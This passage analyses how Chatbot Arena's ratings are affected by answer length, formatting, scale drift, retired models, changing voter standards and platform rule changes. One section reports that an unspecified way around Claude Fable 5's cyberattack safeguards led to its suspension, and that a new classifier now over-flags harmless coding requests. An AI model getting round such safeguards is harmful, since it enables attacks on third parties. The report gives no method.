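Dubois and colleagues came closer to an experiment on length. Their benchmark, AlpacaEval, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. They told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared the results with its normal answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Controlling for length changed these to 41.9% and 51.6%, which cut the gap from about 310 rating points to about 70.

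The concise answers still did worse after the adjustment, perhaps because they left out useful content. Telling a model to write more changes an answer's content as well as its length, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, and it also used an AI judge. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98 when Arena didn't yet adjust for length, which suggests that the AI judge favored long answers even more than Arena's visitors did.

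The research lacks a randomised experiment in which human voters see the same content with and without headings, lists or bold text. LMSYS said in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, but Arena's sentiment study in April 2025 was observational. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026.

### A change of style in the rating history

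Companies change their models' writing style between releases, and raw ratings reflect these changes as well as changes in ability. Suppose a model is rated 1,450 and its successor is equally capable but writes answers twice as long. Under the earlier assumptions, the successor's raw rating would be about 1,496, while its controlled rating would stay at 1,450. The 46-point difference is larger than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. If the successor were instead 46 points better but wrote answers half as long, its raw rating would show no improvement.

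*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found in Arena's data that OpenAI's models became easier to read over time, while Anthropic's became more complex. Models from OpenAI and Google also became more assertive. Arena's style control has no terms for readability or assertiveness, so these shifts could affect both the raw and the controlled ratings.

Caoui also estimated how much the average user gained from better models between July 2024 and July 2025. He attributed 61% of the gain to what he calls model intelligence, which he measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can take in, and the rest to features such as tone, readability and formatting. For coding, intelligence accounted for 71%. These are shares of an estimated benefit to users, not of the rise in Arena's ratings, and people do benefit from answers that are easier to read.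 But they suggest that preferences collected over time reflect both kinds of improvement, in proportions that depend on what people ask.

Arena publishes its text leaderboard history with and without style control, so researchers can check how much a rise depends on the adjustment. If the top raw rating rose by 40 points and the top controlled rating by 15, the other 25 would be associated with longer or more heavily formatted answers. Those 25 points could still include real improvement if the longer answers were more complete, and the 15 could include gains from style that Arena doesn't measure, so the true gain in ability could fall outside the range of 15 to 40 points.

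## Does a given rating mean the same thing in different years?

A given rating does not mean exactly the same thing in different years. Arena keeps one old model at a fixed rating, which stops the whole list from sliding up or down, but the gaps between models can still grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the models. Scale drift is a change over time in what a rating, or a gap between ratings, means. It hardly matters when choosing between this week's leading models, because Arena measures them all on this week's scale. But someone who compares the best model of 2024 with the best model of 2026 could mistake drift for progress, or miss progress that drift has hidden.

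### What the anchor fixes

Arena has held its anchor model, Mixtral, at 1,114 points by adding the same number to every rating, as Huang and colleagues describe. LMArena wrote in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* that anchoring makes scores from different periods "comparable". Adding the same number to every rating fixes the zero point but can't correct the gaps between models' ratings.

Suppose Mixtral's rating is fixed at 1,114 points as the anchor, and two models lead it by 100 and 200 points, so their ratings are 1,214 and 1,314. If every gap later shrinks by a tenth, a new fit gives them 1,204 and 1,294. The models furthest from the anchor move most. The leader in November 2026 had 1,527 points, which is 413 above Mixtral if Arena still holds it at 1,114. A 10% change in the gaps would move that leader by 41 points, more than the distance between first and fifteenth place.

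Arena's scale has only one fixed point, which can't set both the zero and the size of a unit. The Celsius scale traditionally used two, the freezing and boiling points of water. Arena's rating formula doesn't provide a second one. It always converts a preference rate of 60% into a 70-point gap, but the preference rate between two models depends on who votes, what they ask and how often they decline to pick a winner, so the same two models can have a different gap in a different year.

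An anchor model can also leave the site. LLaMA-13B, the anchor in Arena's early code, last appeared in a battle in July 2023, according to the records Chen and colleagues analysed. Mixtral appeared in nearly 82,000 battles between December 2023 and August 2024. But it isn't among the public models that Singh and colleagues recorded with a script in early 2025, so Arena had probably almost stopped showing it by then. If so, only old votes connect Mixtral to the rest of the leaderboard.

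### Comparing models that never met

Most old models have left in the same way. Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked, 205 averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The share was somewhat higher among open models (88–89%) than among proprietary ones (80%). Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* now refers readers to public updates on GitHub for retirements.

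There are good reasons to retire an old model, since its developer may shut it down and a visitor who is given a three-year-old model usually gets a poor answer. After a model is retired, Arena can compare it with models added later only through a chain of intermediate opponents, each of which was available at the same time as the next.

Errors add up along the chain. With n battles between two equally strong models, the gap between them has a standard error of about 347/√n points. If a chain has k links of that kind with independent errors, the variances add, so the standard error of the whole chain is

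√k × 347 / √n

If the total number of battles is instead fixed at N, each of the k links gets N/k battles. The standard error is then k × 347/√N, which grows in proportion to the number of links.

| Links | Standard error, 1,000 battles per link | Standard error, 1,000 battles in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 22 | 44 |
| 9 | 33 | 99 |

Direct battles between old and new models are therefore more efficient than a chain of intermediate comparisons, even when the result is predictable. For two models 400 points apart, 4,000 direct battles give the gap a standard error of about 10 points. Splitting the same number of battles across a chain of four links, each spanning 100 points, gives a standard error of about 23 points.

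The real leaderboard has many chains between any two models, and averaging over them greatly reduces the random error. Some models also stayed on the leaderboard long enough to shorten the chains. OpenAI's GPT-4-0613 appeared in more than 96,000 battles between June 2023 and August 2024. Errors that all the chains share are more worrying, because they don't average out. For example, every link might overstate the newer model's lead by 5 points, perhaps because developers tune new models to whatever visitors are asking at the time. Nine links would then overstate it by 45 points, however many people vote. Independent random errors of 5 points per link would typically add up to only about 15 points, because they partly cancel.

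Singh and colleagues also warn that retiring models could break the chains of battles that link the others. They simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The ranking was correct when any pair could be matched, but four of the seven models were in the wrong places when only some pairs could be. Arena's records were much better connected, at least until August 2024. In the data Chen and colleagues used, which include 106 models with fixed versions, 2,231 of the 5,565 possible pairs had battled. The greater problem is probably that the links date from different periods, when visitors asked different questions and judged the answers differently.

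### When visitors ask for different things

Another simulation by Singh and colleagues shows how retiring a model and changing the mix of questions can combine. Four models, A to D, compete on two kinds of task. Their abilities stay fixed, but each is better at one task than the other. D, for example, loses 90% of its battles against B on task 1 but wins 80% on task 2. The first 1,000 battles are mostly on task 1 and the next 1,000 mostly on task 2. In one version all four models play throughout, and in the other D retires halfway.

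The researchers' published win rates are enough to work out a simplified version by hand. In this version, the first half consists entirely of task 1 and the second half entirely of task 2, both halves have the same number of battles, and all available pairs meet equally often.

| Model | Average score on task 1 | Average score on task 2 | Final rank if D stays | Final rank if D retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
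| A | 48% | 67% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 72% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 53% | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| D | 27% | 63% | 3 | 4 |

If D stays, it beats B and C in most of its later battles and finishes about 17 points above C. If D retires, its rating is based on the task it was bad at, and it finishes about 140 points below C. D's retirement also changes the order of the remaining models. B passes A because it no longer faces D on task 2, where B would usually lose. Singh and colleagues report the same pattern from their simulation, with A and D ranked too low and B and C too high.

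The ranking without retirement, which the paper treats as the true one, is an average over both halves. On task 2 alone the order would be A, D, B, C, so neither ranking shows which models the current visitors would prefer.

The invented win rates are also extreme. B goes from leading D by 382 rating points to trailing it by 241, and nobody has shown a reversal of that size on Arena. The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a leaderboard when the questions change, but not how much this has distorted Arena's ratings.

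The questions have changed. Singh and colleagues plot the languages of Arena's prompts from April 2023 to January 2025 and say that English fell from over 80% to nearly half, though the figures in their text imply a smaller fall, from 76.1% to 56.5%. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese more than doubled to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but was back to 6.2% by January 2025. The data after August 2024 come only from battles involving Cohere's models, so the latest shares are less certain. But LMArena also found that slightly more than half of its prompts were in English in mid-2025.

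Changes in subject are harder to measure, because Arena uses an AI model to sort prompts into categories and has changed that model. LMArena reports a substantial rise in coding and "hard" prompts, and a fall in prompts that test instruction following. It also published the precision and recall of the old and new classifiers. Precision is the share of prompts labeled as belonging to a category that do belong to it, and recall is the share of prompts belonging to the category that are labeled. The share of all prompts that receive a label is the true share times recall divided by precision. If the classifiers did as well on ordinary prompts as in LMArena's test, the switch alone would raise the measured share of hard prompts by about a fifth and halve the measured share of instruction-following prompts. LMArena attributes most of the fall in instruction-following prompts to the switch.

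Even a moderate change in the mix of prompt subjects can change the rating gap between two models when neither model has changed. Suppose model A wins 64% of coding battles against model B and 45% of the others. If coding makes up 10% of the prompts, B leads by about 22 points. If it makes up 26%, as it did on Arena in mid-2025, the two are level. The win rates and the 10% share are invented. A fit that pools votes from both periods would give a gap in between.

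### Voters became harder to please

Chen and colleagues tested whether the voters had changed too. They used the 1.26 million votes in Arena's records from May 2023 to August 2024 that compared two models with fixed versions. These were either dated releases that a company presents as unchanging or open models whose weights stayed the same. They excluded 23 names that could refer to different models from month to month.

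They gave each pair of models its own baseline and then estimated one monthly trend for all of them:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how votes on the same pair changed. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, while the average share of votes rejecting both answers was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs collected at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Visitors rejected both answers more often in the second period for all fourteen, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

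On the site as a whole, visitors rejected answers about as often in August 2024 as in May 2023, although the average model in a battle had improved by 245 points. The share went from 19.4% to 20.6%.

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. In 2024 the share of decisive votes, those that pick a winner, fell by 1.96 points a month from an average of 63.5%. Visitors had become less willing to accept either answer, but they could still tell the answers apart as well as before. The stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes on average, with a trend of 0.00 points a month, and the data rule out a change of more than about 2 points over the seven and a half months.

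This stability doesn't extend back to the site's first months. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during 2023, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its level in May. The fall is uncertain because few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models. If it was real, the gaps between some early models shrank for a reason unrelated to "both are bad" votes.

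### Was it really the voters?

The same trend could arise if people asked harder questions, if companies changed how they ran supposedly fixed models, or if Arena changed its website. To test these explanations, Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in 28 ways. The rise ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in 27 of the 28 estimates. They also tracked individual voters by their scrambled network addresses. The table shows some of the results.

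| Votes included or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, one exchange only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open models only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
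| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 |

Harder questions probably don't explain most of the rise, since it is almost as large after adjusting for difficulty and still appears among easy prompts. However, the records contain no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions. In the closest available comparison, a set of frequently repeated prompts, the rise was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, the only result that wasn't statistically significant.

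Changes in how companies ran the models are harder to rule out. Answers from Llama 3 70B got about 6% longer each month, and those from Claude 3 Opus got about 3% shorter, after adjusting for the opponent and the prompt's length and language. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had stable answer lengths. The rise among pairs of those eight was about a third smaller than in the full data, but still clear.

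The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that voters changed, because they compare votes from the same network address at different times, though the last row includes only 11,642 votes. New voters also became harsher. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models, presumably because using other AI products had raised their standards. Seeing a strong model on Arena didn't make voters harsher in their next battle, so the change seems gradual.

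Better AI is a plausible cause, but the study can't establish it. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit equally well. The votes also don't show whether people demanded more or read more carefully and noticed more mistakes.

The data are also concentrated in a short period, with 92% of the votes cast in 2024 and half on pairs that Arena compared for about two months or less. Among the few pairs compared for at least six months, mostly older open models, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The records end in August 2024, so they can't show whether or how fast standards have risen since then.

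### How harsher voters shrink a gap

Arena has counted "both are bad" votes as ties, so all of this can affect the ratings. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion that the user ehalit opened on Hugging Face, a participant quotes the lines of Arena's early Elo code that give both kinds of vote a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues also count each as half a win in their own Bradley–Terry ratings. In the introductory example for Arena-Rank, its newer published code, LMArena passes all the votes to the rating model, including the "both are bad" ones, but doesn't say how the package scores them.

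If undecided votes count as half a win, they pull the stronger model's score towards 50%. With d for the share of decisive votes, a model that wins 66.5% of them scores

0.5 + d × (0.665 − 0.5)

In 2024 the share of votes that picked a winner fell from roughly 70% to 56%, judging from its average and monthly trend. The stronger model scores 61.6% when that share is 70%, a lead of 82 points, and 59.2% when it is 56%, a lead of 65 points. The lead shrinks by a fifth even though visitors who pick a winner still prefer the stronger model just as often.

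This calculation is an illustration, not a measured change in Arena's ratings. It treats thousands of different pairs as one and fits the early and late votes separately. Pooling equal numbers of votes from the start and end of the period would give a lead of 73 points. For a more one-sided pair, where the stronger model wins 90% of decisive votes, the same fall in the decisive share would shrink the lead from 220 points to 168.

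The effect on a history of the best models could be much smaller, because the calculation follows the same old pairs of models as standards rise. New models face higher standards, but they also give better answers. Across all of Arena's battles, the monthly share of "both are bad" votes stayed between 13.8% and 20.6%. If ordinary ties stay at their average of 18.7%, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the example gap from 79 points to 71.

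Rating gaps can also widen when fewer votes are undecided. About 36% of Arena's votes were undecided between May 2023 and August 2024, compared with perhaps 24% among the leading models in autumn 2026. The next table shows the rating gap at each share when one model wins 66.5% of the decisive votes against another.

| Undecided votes | Lead of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 44% | 65 points |
| 36% | 75 points |
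| 30% | 82 points |
| 24% | 89 points |
| None counted | 119 points |

On these assumptions, the same preference would produce a rating gap about 14 points larger in autumn 2026 than in the earlier period, so a series of equally large improvements would look like accelerating progress.

Comparing rankings wouldn't reveal this kind of drift, and neither would correlating the ratings. If every gap between ratings shrinks by a fifth, the correlation between the old and new ratings is still exactly 1. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings that include undecided votes and ratings that leave them out, but the gaps in the two sets could still differ in size.

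### Keeping the scale steady

The simplest fix for this problem is to drop undecided votes. In the example, the lead would then be 119 points in both periods. But undecided votes can be informative. If two models give equally good answers nine times in ten, and one wins two-thirds of the remaining battles, a 119-point gap greatly exaggerates how often a user would notice the difference. Dropping undecided votes also doesn't correct for changes in the prompts.

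A more general remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the battles as references. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Without a correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. They then estimated the general trend for each model from pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that trend. The average rise fell to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise. So the drift was largely common to all models, as a correction based on reference models requires.

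This method has been used to correct the share of "both are bad" votes, but nobody seems to have applied it to the size of rating gaps. That would require at least two reference models with clearly different ratings. If the gap between them was 82 points in January and 65 in August, multiplying the August gaps by 82/65, or 1.26, would put them on the January scale. With 10,000 battles between the pair in each period, that multiplier would be uncertain by about 7%, or 28 points for a model 400 points from the anchor, so several reference pairs would be better than one. Open models suit this purpose because no company can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

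Another method uses existing votes to fit ratings separately for each period, such as a quarter. For models that took part in two successive quarters, one can then plot their later ratings against their earlier ones. If the points lie along a line with a slope of 0.8, the later gaps between models are 80% as large as the earlier ones, and dividing them by 0.8 corrects them. Models far from the line have gained or lost for some other reason, such as a change in the questions. The battle records that Chen and colleagues used are public, so anyone could try this for 2023 and 2024.

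The method needs models of very different strengths in both periods, because the slope is hard to estimate from models of similar strength. Arena's retirements tend to remove the weakest models, which would be the most useful for this estimate. Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the bottom 30% separately among proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. That would be fairer to open models and would keep more of the chains intact, but it would still remove weak models.

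A leaderboard can also give every new model the same test, as *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does for translation between Japanese and English. The researchers saved translations of 70 texts by 20 models, ranging from very weak to very strong. Each new model translates the same texts, and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares its work with each of the saved translations. This takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7. The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model to those results and the saved results among the 20 original models. They never put two new models into the same fit, so a later arrival can't change an earlier model's score. If they replace the set of opponents, they give the new set its own version number and don't treat scores from different versions as comparable.

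Lin and Lensenmayer contrast their setup with the drifting Elo scores of Chatbot Arena. The comparison is partly out of date, because Arena dropped Elo in 2023, but it is still true that their texts, opponents and judge stay the same while Arena's change.

A fixed test eventually becomes too easy. The strongest of the 20 opponents already wins 96% of its comparisons and scores 9.94 out of 10, while the next strongest scores 9.89. Inverting the scoring formula shows that this 0.05 difference equals roughly 100 points on Arena's scale, so the test has little room to show further progress. The researchers could add stronger opponents, but they would have to connect the old scale to the new one, as Arena does.

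The choice of opponents also affects the result, especially when there is only one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares Arena's ranking of AI models with rankings based on an AI judge's comparisons of each model with a single fixed opponent. These rankings put about 71% of model pairs in the same order as Arena's when the opponent was Athene V2 Chat, and about 77% when it was GPT-4.1 Mini.

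Arena could use fixed opponents and still keep human voters, for example by sending a small share of its battles to a permanent set of old prompts and saved answers. Chen and colleagues note that this would hold both the questions and the models constant. They also suggest asking visitors in every battle which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a change in standards couldn't affect the record of preferences. In November 2026, Arena introduced "stable score anchoring" on its leaderboards for AI agents, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

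## How do changes in the platform's rules and records alter the history?

Arena has changed how it collects, filters and scores votes more than a dozen times since 2023. Some of these changes moved the ratings of models that had stayed the same.

In an early example, two open models lost more than 100 points each in the week after launch, when LMSYS added much stronger models, including GPT-4. Oasst-Pythia-12B fell from 1,065 in LMSYS's launch post of 3 May 2023 to 928 in its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), and Alpaca-13B fell from 1,008 to 904. Under online Elo the winner gains exactly what the loser drops, so the average rating stayed at 1,000 and the older models had to fall as the stronger ones rose. Noise also played a part, since Oasst-Pythia-12B fell 33 points further than Alpaca-13B.

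### A dated list of breaks

The table lists the main changes to the text leaderboard. Entries from July 2025 onward come mostly from Arena's changelog, which starts that month, and earlier ones from blog posts and policies. Arena has kept its old tables as published, so a change that also applied to old votes would move existing models' ratings in the next table. The last column shows whether each change applied to old votes.

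| Date | Change | Did Arena recalculate older ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2023 | Bradley–Terry model replaces online Elo; GPT-4 splits into two dated versions | Yes, from the whole vote history |
| Between June 2023 and July 2025 | LLaMA-13B becomes the anchor at 800, then Mixtral at 1,114 | Yes, by adding one number to every rating |
| 28 August 2024 | Style control appears as an alternative score | Yes, alongside the raw ratings |
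| By 26 August 2025 | Style control becomes the default score | Arena publishes both versions |
| 27 May 2025 | New website lets visitors continue after a vote | No, but new votes join the old ones in one fit |
| 14 July 2025 | Stricter filters for repeated prompts and for questions about a model's identity | Probably |
| 23 July 2025 | New weights for battles, new interval formula | Yes |
| 8 and 17 September 2025 | Filters for image requests and for odd voting patterns | Not stated |
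| 16 October 2025 | Narrower definition of a coding prompt | Yes, in the coding category |
| 13 January 2026 | Existing filters apply more consistently to all votes | Yes, with small changes in rank |
| By 30 April 2026 | Roughly uniform sampling replaces fixed extra weights for new and leading models | No |
| 12 May 2026 | Battles inserted into ordinary chats count | Yes, with votes back to March |
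| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 restarts from votes cast since 1 July | Only Fable 5, and the text leaderboard is not named |

Chiang and colleagues found that Elo and the method that replaced it gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking. A change in the records altered the history more, when the platform split a single entry called GPT-4 into two, rated 49 points apart.

The change of anchor is hard to date. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), LLaMA-13B had 826 points, so LMSYS wasn't yet holding it at 800. By July 2025, LMArena was holding Mixtral at 1,114. If LMSYS chose that number because it was already Mixtral's score, the switch didn't change any scores. Otherwise, it shifted every model's score by the same amount, which creates a false jump between tables from before and after the switch but doesn't affect the gaps between models within each table.

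The date when style control became the default is also uncertain. LMSYS (2024) introduced it as a first version for people to experiment with. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automated copy from 25 June 2025, was still sorted by the raw score, with a Google model first at 1,477. The copy may have come from the old site, which LMArena kept running after the relaunch. On 26 August, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied style effects in search, which implies that other leaderboards already used the adjusted score. Comparing that 1,477 with the 1,527 of November 2026 gives a rise of 50 points, but the first score is raw and the second is adjusted.

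Filters and sampling rules have less obvious effects. In May 2025, LMArena thinned out the most common 0.1% of prompts, and by July it had extended this to the most common 0.5%. It also sampled the top ten models three times as often as normal, and new models more often still. Arena says its weights keep the ratings unbiased under any sampling rule. The weights can correct for how often two models were compared but not for when, which matters because visitors' prompts and standards have changed over the years.

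Some changes affect only the records. On 5 August 2025, Arena's vote totals rose because it began counting battles against models no longer on the list. The ratings already used those battles, so a researcher who estimated sampling noise from the totals would see a false gain in precision. In December 2025, Arena renamed grok-4-fast as grok-4-fast-chat, so a program that matches models by name could count the renamed model as a new one. In November 2025, LMArena replaced shared ranks with raw ranks and rank spreads, which created a break in the history of ranks but not in the ratings.

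### Voting again in the same conversation

The new website of May 2025 let visitors ask a follow-up question after voting. Arena then drew two new models and gave both the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model received the earlier answer from its own side of the screen.

LMArena numbers the votes in such a session and calls this number the evaluation order. In its data from 17 April to 25 July 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and one session reached 118 votes. All of these votes counted towards the leaderboard.

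LMArena measured the effect of later votes by fitting the ratings twice, once with first votes only and once with all votes. Including later votes lowered the ratings of every Gemini model, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick. The effect can easily exceed sampling noise. For example, a model might win 55% of first votes against equally rated opponents but only 50% of later ones. If later votes make up 30% of its total, its overall win rate is 53.5%, and its rating is about 10 points lower than it would be with first votes alone.

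LMArena then looked only at battles where the previous winner was also a Gemini model. In those battles, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less from the first vote to the second, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash declined even less. LMArena concluded that Gemini models do better when they continue from Gemini's own answers.

That may be right, but the restricted data also over-represent visitors who like Gemini's answers, because a Gemini answer is the previous winner only if the visitor has just voted for it. The platform could separate the two explanations by carrying forward one of the two earlier answers at random, whatever the vote. The same analysis of OpenAI's models gave mixed results, so there doesn't seem to be a general rule that a model does best after an answer from its own family.

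Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later votes, which LMArena attributes to its strength in long conversations. If so, counting all votes adds useful information that first votes lack. But the resulting ratings measure something slightly different from the ratings before 27 May 2025, so a model that was on the site before and after that date could gain or lose points without any change to its weights.

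### Battles inserted into ordinary chats

In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May it started counting votes from these battles, and it planned to add the earlier ones over the following month.

The inserted battles start in the middle of a conversation. Arena reports that their prompts are longer and harder than those in ordinary battles, and more often involve coding or detailed instructions. A model that handles such prompts well gains when these battles are added, even if nobody's opinion of its answers has changed.

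Arena counts an inserted battle only if the visitor picks a winner, which widens the gaps between ratings. If a model wins 66.5% of decisive votes against another and 36% of all votes are undecided, as in Arena's older data, it leads by 75 points. Arena doesn't publish the share of votes that come from inserted battles, but if it were a quarter and preferences in those battles were the same, the undecided share would fall to 27% and the lead would grow to 85 points.

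Arena's corrections for the two biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, enter the rating model in the same way as the terms for style:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + style terms + h₁ × D + h₂ × S

Arena names the two features but does not give their exact coding. The natural choice is to set D to 1 in an inserted battle and 0 otherwise, with A on the left. S would be 1 if only A comes from the same company as the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates h₁ and h₂ together with the models' strengths.

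The bias towards the left would mostly cancel out even without a correction, provided each model appears equally often on both sides. The company bias wouldn't, because it depends on which models people choose to chat with. Suppose the company bias is 30 points, and one company's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of chats while another's wrote them in 5%. The first company's models would gain roughly 10 points on the second's in these battles.

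A single coefficient for all companies may not fully remove this bias. In the 2025 data, Gemini models did better after Gemini's answers, while the results for OpenAI's models were mixed. If that pattern still holds, the average correction would be too small for Google and too large for OpenAI.

Arena added the older votes gradually, so the change has no single date in the published tables. Over the same weeks, it also added Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to the text leaderboard. Movements in the top ratings from mid-May to mid-June 2026 therefore reflect both the new models and the new kind of vote.

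### Why Claude Fable 5 started again

On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings for code, images, documents and search, using only votes from 1 July or later. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but the cutoff matches the date the model returned after a suspension.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June and suspended it three days later, when the US government put it under export controls. The government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and restored access on 1 July. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

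The name Claude Fable 5 therefore referred to a somewhat different product in July. Arena most likely restarted the ratings so they would describe the version people could now use. A restart makes particular sense for code, where the new classifier interferes most.

This explanation fits the text leaderboard less well. Arena (2026) announced on 1 July that Fable 5 was back in text battles too, but the changelog doesn't list text among the restarted leaderboards. If Arena kept the June text votes, they probably have little effect on the rating now. Fable 5 had 27,189 text votes in early September. If 3,000 of them were from June, and the new classifier lowered the model's true rating by 20 points, the pooled rating would be about 2 points too high.

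Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards again in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology requests now switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Arena's changelog shows no second restart. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* had already warned that any score taken with classifiers on is "a moving target", because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

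Listing the two versions of GPT-4 separately, as LMSYS did, preserves the history better than restarting the rating under the same name, because both ratings remain visible. A restart removes the earlier rating from all later tables, so anyone comparing tables from before and after it sees a sudden change in the rating of what appears to be the same model.

### When the labels changed

LMArena replaced Meta's Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 as the AI model that sorts prompts into categories. It tested both against labels from four larger models, counting a prompt as part of a category if at least two of the four put it there.

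The error rates in that test imply that the switch halved the measured share of instruction-following prompts and raised that of hard prompts by about a fifth, as already described. The switch should also have lowered the measured share of mathematics prompts by only about 4% and left that of creative writing unchanged, so most of any large fall in those two categories must have another cause.

The change in labeling standards doesn't affect the overall ratings, which use every prompt. But the drop in instruction following appears in LMArena's charts only because older prompts kept their old labels. As a result, the instruction-following leaderboard mixed prompts chosen by two standards. When Arena narrowed its coding category in October 2025, it avoided this problem by applying the new rule to old prompts too.

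### Vintages and recalculated histories

There are two ways to build a history from ratings like these. The first is to collect the tables as Arena published them. Each table is a vintage, the term economists use for each successive published version of a statistic such as GDP. The second is to recalculate the ratings from all the votes available today, using today's rules, and plot each model's new rating at its release date.

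Vintages record the ratings people saw at the time, including the effects of rule changes, such as Oasst-Pythia's fall of 137 points in one week. They also include each new leader's early luck. When Gemini 4 Carbon replaced Argon at the top in autumn 2026, the estimated gap between them was 3 points based on their debut ratings, 4 in a mid-November table and 7 on 22 November.

A recalculated history applies one set of rules throughout, and its ratings are less noisy because they include later votes. But it treats votes cast years apart as measurements of the same thing. Suppose A wins 60% of 5,000 battles against B in 2024, a rating gap of 70 points. In 2026, after a change in the prompts, it wins 64% of another 5,000, a gap of 100. Neither a recalculated history nor the tables as originally published would show the change from 70 to 100. The recalculated history fits all the votes together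 and shows a gap of 85 in both years. The original tables show the gap growing gradually from 70 to 85, because each new table also includes the old votes.

Recalculation can also remove models. LMArena's 2025 policy allowed it to drop a model from the leaderboard a month after the model went offline, so a history built only from the current table can omit a former leader.

The safest way to measure a step is usually to take the gap between the old and new leaders within a single vintage, ideally one from a few weeks after the new model's debut, when it has had time to collect votes. A change of anchor shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap, but a change that stretches all the gaps, such as counting fewer ties, still does.

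### Which records are public

Arena has released a dataset of the leaderboards it has published since May 2023, with a publication date for every entry. The full version covers ten leaderboards, four of which, including text, come both with and without style control. In its announcement, Arena plots the average score of the top five text models rising from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 and calls this "the march of progress". The plot starts on the old Elo scale, where 1,000 was the average of whichever models were on the site, so the rise of nearly 500 points was not measured on a single scale.

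The dataset also has gaps. In the Hugging Face discussion *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on the site but missing from the data. Arena's representative updated the table by hand and promised to look into the automatic process. A manual update fixes the latest table but doesn't necessarily restore the missed days. Independent copies can help check such gaps. In *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores*, mathewhe saved daily versions with date tags, though the copy dated 28 January 2025 comes from well before this problem.

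Refitting the ratings requires the votes themselves, and these are much less complete:

| Public record | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early conversation sample | April–June 2023 | 33,000 battles with full text, votes and scrambled user identifiers |
| Large vote log | May 2023–August 2024 | Over a million votes, without the prompts |
| 2025 conversation sample | 17 April–25 July 2025 | About 140,000 battles with full text, session numbers and style measures |

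Researchers can use the first sample, released by LMSYS (2023), to study what early visitors asked. With the large log, which Chen and colleagues used to study voters' standards, anyone can recalculate the ratings month by month under different rules. The 2025 sample records the evaluation order of each vote, so researchers can repeat LMArena's comparison of first and later votes.

The 2025 sample is only about 1.5% as large as the November 2026 leaderboard's vote total. Stanford AIMS Lab's version of the sample, *Arena 140K*, has 128,287 comparisons among 53 models. Each model has about 4,800 votes on average, enough for a margin of error of roughly ±10 points. The Stanford version also scores a "both are bad" vote as a loss for both models, whereas Arena has counted it as a tie, so the same votes can produce different ratings.

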